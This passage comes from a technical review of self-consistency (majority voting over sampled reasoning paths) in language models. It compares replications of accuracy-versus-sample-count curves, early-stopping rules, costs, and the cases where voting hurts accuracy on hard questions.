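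Wang and colleagues report that the share of paths that reached the most common answer was "highly correlated with accuracy" on GSM8K. They suggest using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, likewise found that answers that appeared more often were more likely to be correct.

Voting can work well without that correlation, which compares different questions, because the vote only chooses between answers to the same question. In the original toy benchmark, with very many paths, the winning answer gets 70% of the votes both on questions where each path has a 0.7 chance of being correct and on those where the chance is 0.3, where the winning answer is wrong. The vote is therefore correct on two thirds of the questions with 70% agreement and on all of those with 55% agreement. Accuracy is lower where agreement is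 higher, yet voting still raises the score from 56.3% to 75%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that agreement among sampled answers can be an unreliable sign of correctness on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Agreement was still somewhat informative for Qwen, whose vote was correct on only 36.9% of all the questions. Llama's high-agreement answers were less accurate than its low-agreement ones, though the high-agreement group had only 21 of the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for the main test. Bahuguna could not identify why agreement failed.

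## Have later studies found the same curve?

Later studies have found broadly the same curve with newer models. Accuracy on the 2022 benchmarks rises and then flattens as more paths are sampled, and 10 paths usually give most of the gain that 40 do. How soon the curve flattens depends on the model, the task and the sampling temperature. On harder questions, voting can raise the average score while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most of the questions.

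### Close replications

The closest replications take a majority vote on the original benchmarks, using models available to outside researchers. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They used Wei and colleagues' prompts and a temperature of 0.7, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and joining the last letters of words. The last column gives the improvement over greedy decoding with 10 paths as a share of the improvement with 40.

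| Model and benchmark | Greedy | 10 paths | 20 | 40 | Share at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 87.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.1 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 73% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 83.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 74.2 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 65.3 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 67% |
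| GPT-4, last letters | 93.1 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, last letters | 80.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B, last letters | 14.9 | 21.2 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 75% |

These results support the advice to start with 5 or 10 paths more strongly than the 2022 numbers do. Ten paths gave at least two thirds of the gain in all nine cases. In seven of these cases, Li and colleagues also tried votes of about six or seven paths, which gave 63% to 82% of the gain. The weakest model needed the most paths. It got 73% of the gain on GSM8K, close to the 68% for LaMDA in 2022.

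Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Voting for Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy rose more slowly as the number of paths increased. They sampled GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, about twice the usual setting, and also tested the Codex engine code-davinci-002 and Meta's LLaMA-7B.

| Model and benchmark | 10 paths | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 82.6 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
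| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 84.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 75.7 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-3.5, last letters, no exemplars | 62.4 | 79.8 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| code-davinci-002, GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | 8.5 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Accuracy on SVAMP and StrategyQA barely changed beyond 20 paths, but on GSM8K it was still rising at 40. The last-letters task without exemplars is the clearest exception to the advice, since going from 10 to 40 paths added 27.5 points.

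The two GPT-3.5 curves on GSM8K cross. With 10 paths, the lower temperature scored 84.1% and the higher one 82.6%. With 40 paths, the lower temperature scored 85.7% and the higher one 87.9%. This fits the earlier finding that lower temperatures do better with few paths and higher ones with many. The prompts also differed slightly, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

The code-davinci-002 row gives a curve that was missing from the 2022 paper. If greedy decoding scored about 60%, as it did in the 2022 paper, sampling 10 paths gave roughly three quarters of the gain from sampling 40.

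*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) also tested code-davinci-002 with 40 paths, where the 2022 curve ends. The model scored 79.0% on StrategyQA, compared with 79.8% in 2022. It scored 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0%, but there it wrote a short program to compute each answer, so the two GSM8K scores come from different methods.

Scores for the same model can differ a lot between studies. Xue and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 92.7% on GSM8K with two paths, which should score about the same as one, and 95.2% with four. They found no significant improvement between four and ten. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 never scored above 89.3%. Both curves flattened early, but combining the start of one with the end of the other would give a badly wrong estimate of the gain from sampling more paths.

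### What stopping rules show about redundant paths

Several of these studies tried to reduce the computation needed for voting by stopping early on some questions. Li and colleagues sample five paths at a time and stop as soon as all five in a batch agree. If no batch agrees, they vote over all 40 paths. Aggarwal and colleagues check after every path and stop once they estimate a 95% probability that the leading answer is truly more likely than the runner-up. By their formula, four paths are enough if they all agree, and seven are enough if six agree.

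On GSM8K, the batch rule used this many paths on average:

| Model | Paths used, out of 40 | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 89.29 | 89.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 85.67 | 85.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.2 | 21.74 | 21.75 |

The 80.1% saving in Li and colleagues' abstract applies only to GPT-4; the saving with Llama-2-7B was 22%. The abstract also gives savings of 76.8% on StrategyQA and 78.5% on CommonsenseQA, but the results table swaps these two figures.

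The savings differ because agreement depends on how often a model gives the same answer. If an answer comes up on 95% of paths, five in a row agree on it 77% of the time, but if it comes up on 70%, they agree only 17% of the time. GPT-4 must therefore have given nearly the same answer every time on most GSM8K questions, and the other 35 paths could hardly have changed the vote on those questions.

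The rule can stop on an answer other than the model's most likely one, but it rarely does. Any other answer has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that a given batch of five agrees on it is at most 1 in 32. With GPT-4, the rule and the full vote chose the same answer on 99.7% of GSM8K questions. Both rules stop sampling when further votes would probably not change the answer, whether or not it is correct, so they also stop early when a model makes the same mistake on every path.

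An average of 15 paths can also give a different accuracy from 15 paths on every question. GPT-3.5 scored 85.67% with the stopping rule and 84.82% with a fixed number of paths close to the rule's average. The rule samples fewer paths on questions where the model's answers all agree and more on questions where they don't. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's first three paths agreed on 57.5% of SVAMP problems, and that it answered 95.7% of those correctly.

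Sampling fewer paths doesn't reduce the cost proportionally, because each new request has to send the exemplars again. Li and colleagues put the cost of a GSM8K question with GPT-3.5 at 0.84 cents for 40 paths in one request and 0.52 cents with their batches, which used 63% fewer paths but cost only 38% less. Checking after every path cost 0.87 cents, slightly more than requesting all 40 at once.

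### Beyond 40 paths

Li and colleagues sampled up to 64 paths at a temperature of 0.5 on MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes.

| Model | Greedy | 16 paths | 32 | 40 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.1 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

All three curves were still rising at 40 paths, but going from 40 to 64 added at most 0.6 points. Sampling 16 paths gave 77% to 86% of the gain from sampling 64. Doubling from 32 to 64 paths added less than doubling from 16 to 32 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while both doublings added 0.3 points for Llama-2-7B.

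Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on technical text, is an earlier example of sampling many paths. Li and colleagues followed its 2022 paper in using 64. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask One More Time!*, quote Minerva's GSM8K scores as 58.8% without voting and 78.5% with it. That gain of 19.7 points is slightly larger than PaLM's.

The longest run is in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 samples per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The paper also compared majority voting with reward models, which are separate models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of these methods, including majority voting, was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one problem.

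On some tasks, accuracy levels off much sooner. *Reasoning in Token Economies* reports that self-consistency accuracy rose smoothly up to 20 paths on five benchmarks with GPT-3.5. But in a test with 100 samples from GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, accuracy levelled off very early. Tree-of-thoughts, a method in which the model explores and evaluates partial solutions, did far better with the same compute budget.

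### Choosing the answer without counting

Extra samples can contain useful information even when the voting curve is flat. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) sampled Llama-3.1-8B up to 99 times per question and trained a small ranking model to choose among the answers. The ranker's inputs are how often each answer appears, how long it is, how close in meaning it is to the others, and how coherent the reasoning behind it is. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects, the ranker did better with 18 samples than majority voting did with 99. Unlike majority voting, the ranker has to be trained on questions with known answers.

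In Lin and colleagues' self-agreement method, the model reads its own sampled paths and picks the answer that most of them reached. They report that accuracy "nearly converges" at 5 or 10 paths and give users the same advice as Wang et al. (2022). This is weaker support than it seems, because their curve combines three tasks in one test, uses no exemplars and depends on how well GPT-3.5 reads its own output. They also ran an ordinary vote over 20 paths, with exemplars, which raised GPT-3.5's GSM8K score from 70.0% to 80.3%, consistent with the close replications.

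### Newer models

GSM8K is now too easy to separate leading models, and Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting has become wasteful for the same reason. In Loo's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points with 20 paths on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose until about 10 paths, then fell slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google trained to reason at length before answering, scored 98% on MATH-500 with one path, 99.2% with 3 and 99.6% with 15.

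Loo concludes from the decline that extra paths add noise when a model is already reliable, but the evidence is weak. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question, and a slight fall could easily be chance. Loo also had a second model read the paths and choose the most consistent answer, instead of counting votes, and another model marked that answer. A longer list of paths could confuse the model that chooses, which would be a problem with that step and not with voting. In a true majority vote, adding paths still tends to produce the correct answer despite an occasional wrong path, as long as the correct answer is the most likely one.

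Gemini 2.5 Pro's result can also support the opposite conclusion, because its error rate fell by four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%. But on 250 questions that would be four fewer mistakes, which is too few to rule out luck. Even if no answer had changed from right to wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Loo's argument about cost is stronger, since those few corrections took about 15 times as many tokens.

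Voting still helped weaker models when the questions were maths problems about images. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested models on MathVista, a set of such problems. Compared with a single chain of thought, voting raised accuracy by 8.5 to 10.4 points for three open models and by 2.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, fell from 84.8% to 84.4%. All the printed scores are consistent with a test of 211 questions, in which case Gemini got one fewer question right with voting.

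Testing reasoning-trained models on problems they often get wrong would be more informative than another test where accuracy is already near 100%. Bahuguna tried to run three such models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but could not get usable measurements from paid hosting services on a small budget.

### Harm on hard questions

Bahuguna did test two small models without that training. Voting over 64 paths raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, although it lowered expected accuracy on most of the 198 questions (56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama).

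Both can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. If voting lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of 57 questions and raises it by 20 points on each of another 43, average accuracy over the 100 rises by 2.9 points. Having four options makes this pattern more likely. When a wrong answer wins the vote with many samples, the correct answer had a probability below 50%, so accuracy on that question falls by less than 50 points. When the correct answer wins, its probability may have been only just above 25%, so accuracy can rise by nearly 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70, all within these limits.

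The share of harmed questions is less alarming than it sounds, because it adds little to how often the vote was wrong. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for most questions, so a vote over all of them has only one outcome, right or wrong. If the vote is wrong, the question counts as harmed even when just one of the 64 samples was correct. Llama's vote was wrong on 68.7% of the questions, and 65.7% counted as harmed. Voting still hurts someone who needs an answer to one of these questions, because it reduces a small chance of being right to almost none.

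The rise in Qwen's average also depends on which questions are counted. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for the main test, Qwen scored 31.8% with one path and the same with 64. Llama's score on those questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5%.

Yang and colleagues measured harm differently, by comparing a vote over five paths with the greedy answer to the same question. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight combinations, but it introduced many errors as well as correcting many. For the uncompressed Qwen on GSM8K, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 12% of questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 10.5%.

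The exception was the compressed Qwen on MATH-500, whose accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. Voting corrected 8 wrong answers and made 14 correct ones wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that voting makes the model worse.

Yang and colleagues found that in 80% to 90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. They conclude that sampling more paths is not the obvious remedy, because the correct answer was often already among the five and lost. But two votes out of five are weak evidence of which answer the model is most likely to give. More paths would identify that answer, and would fix the result wherever that answer is correct. Yang and colleagues sampled only five paths, so their data can't show how often that would happen.
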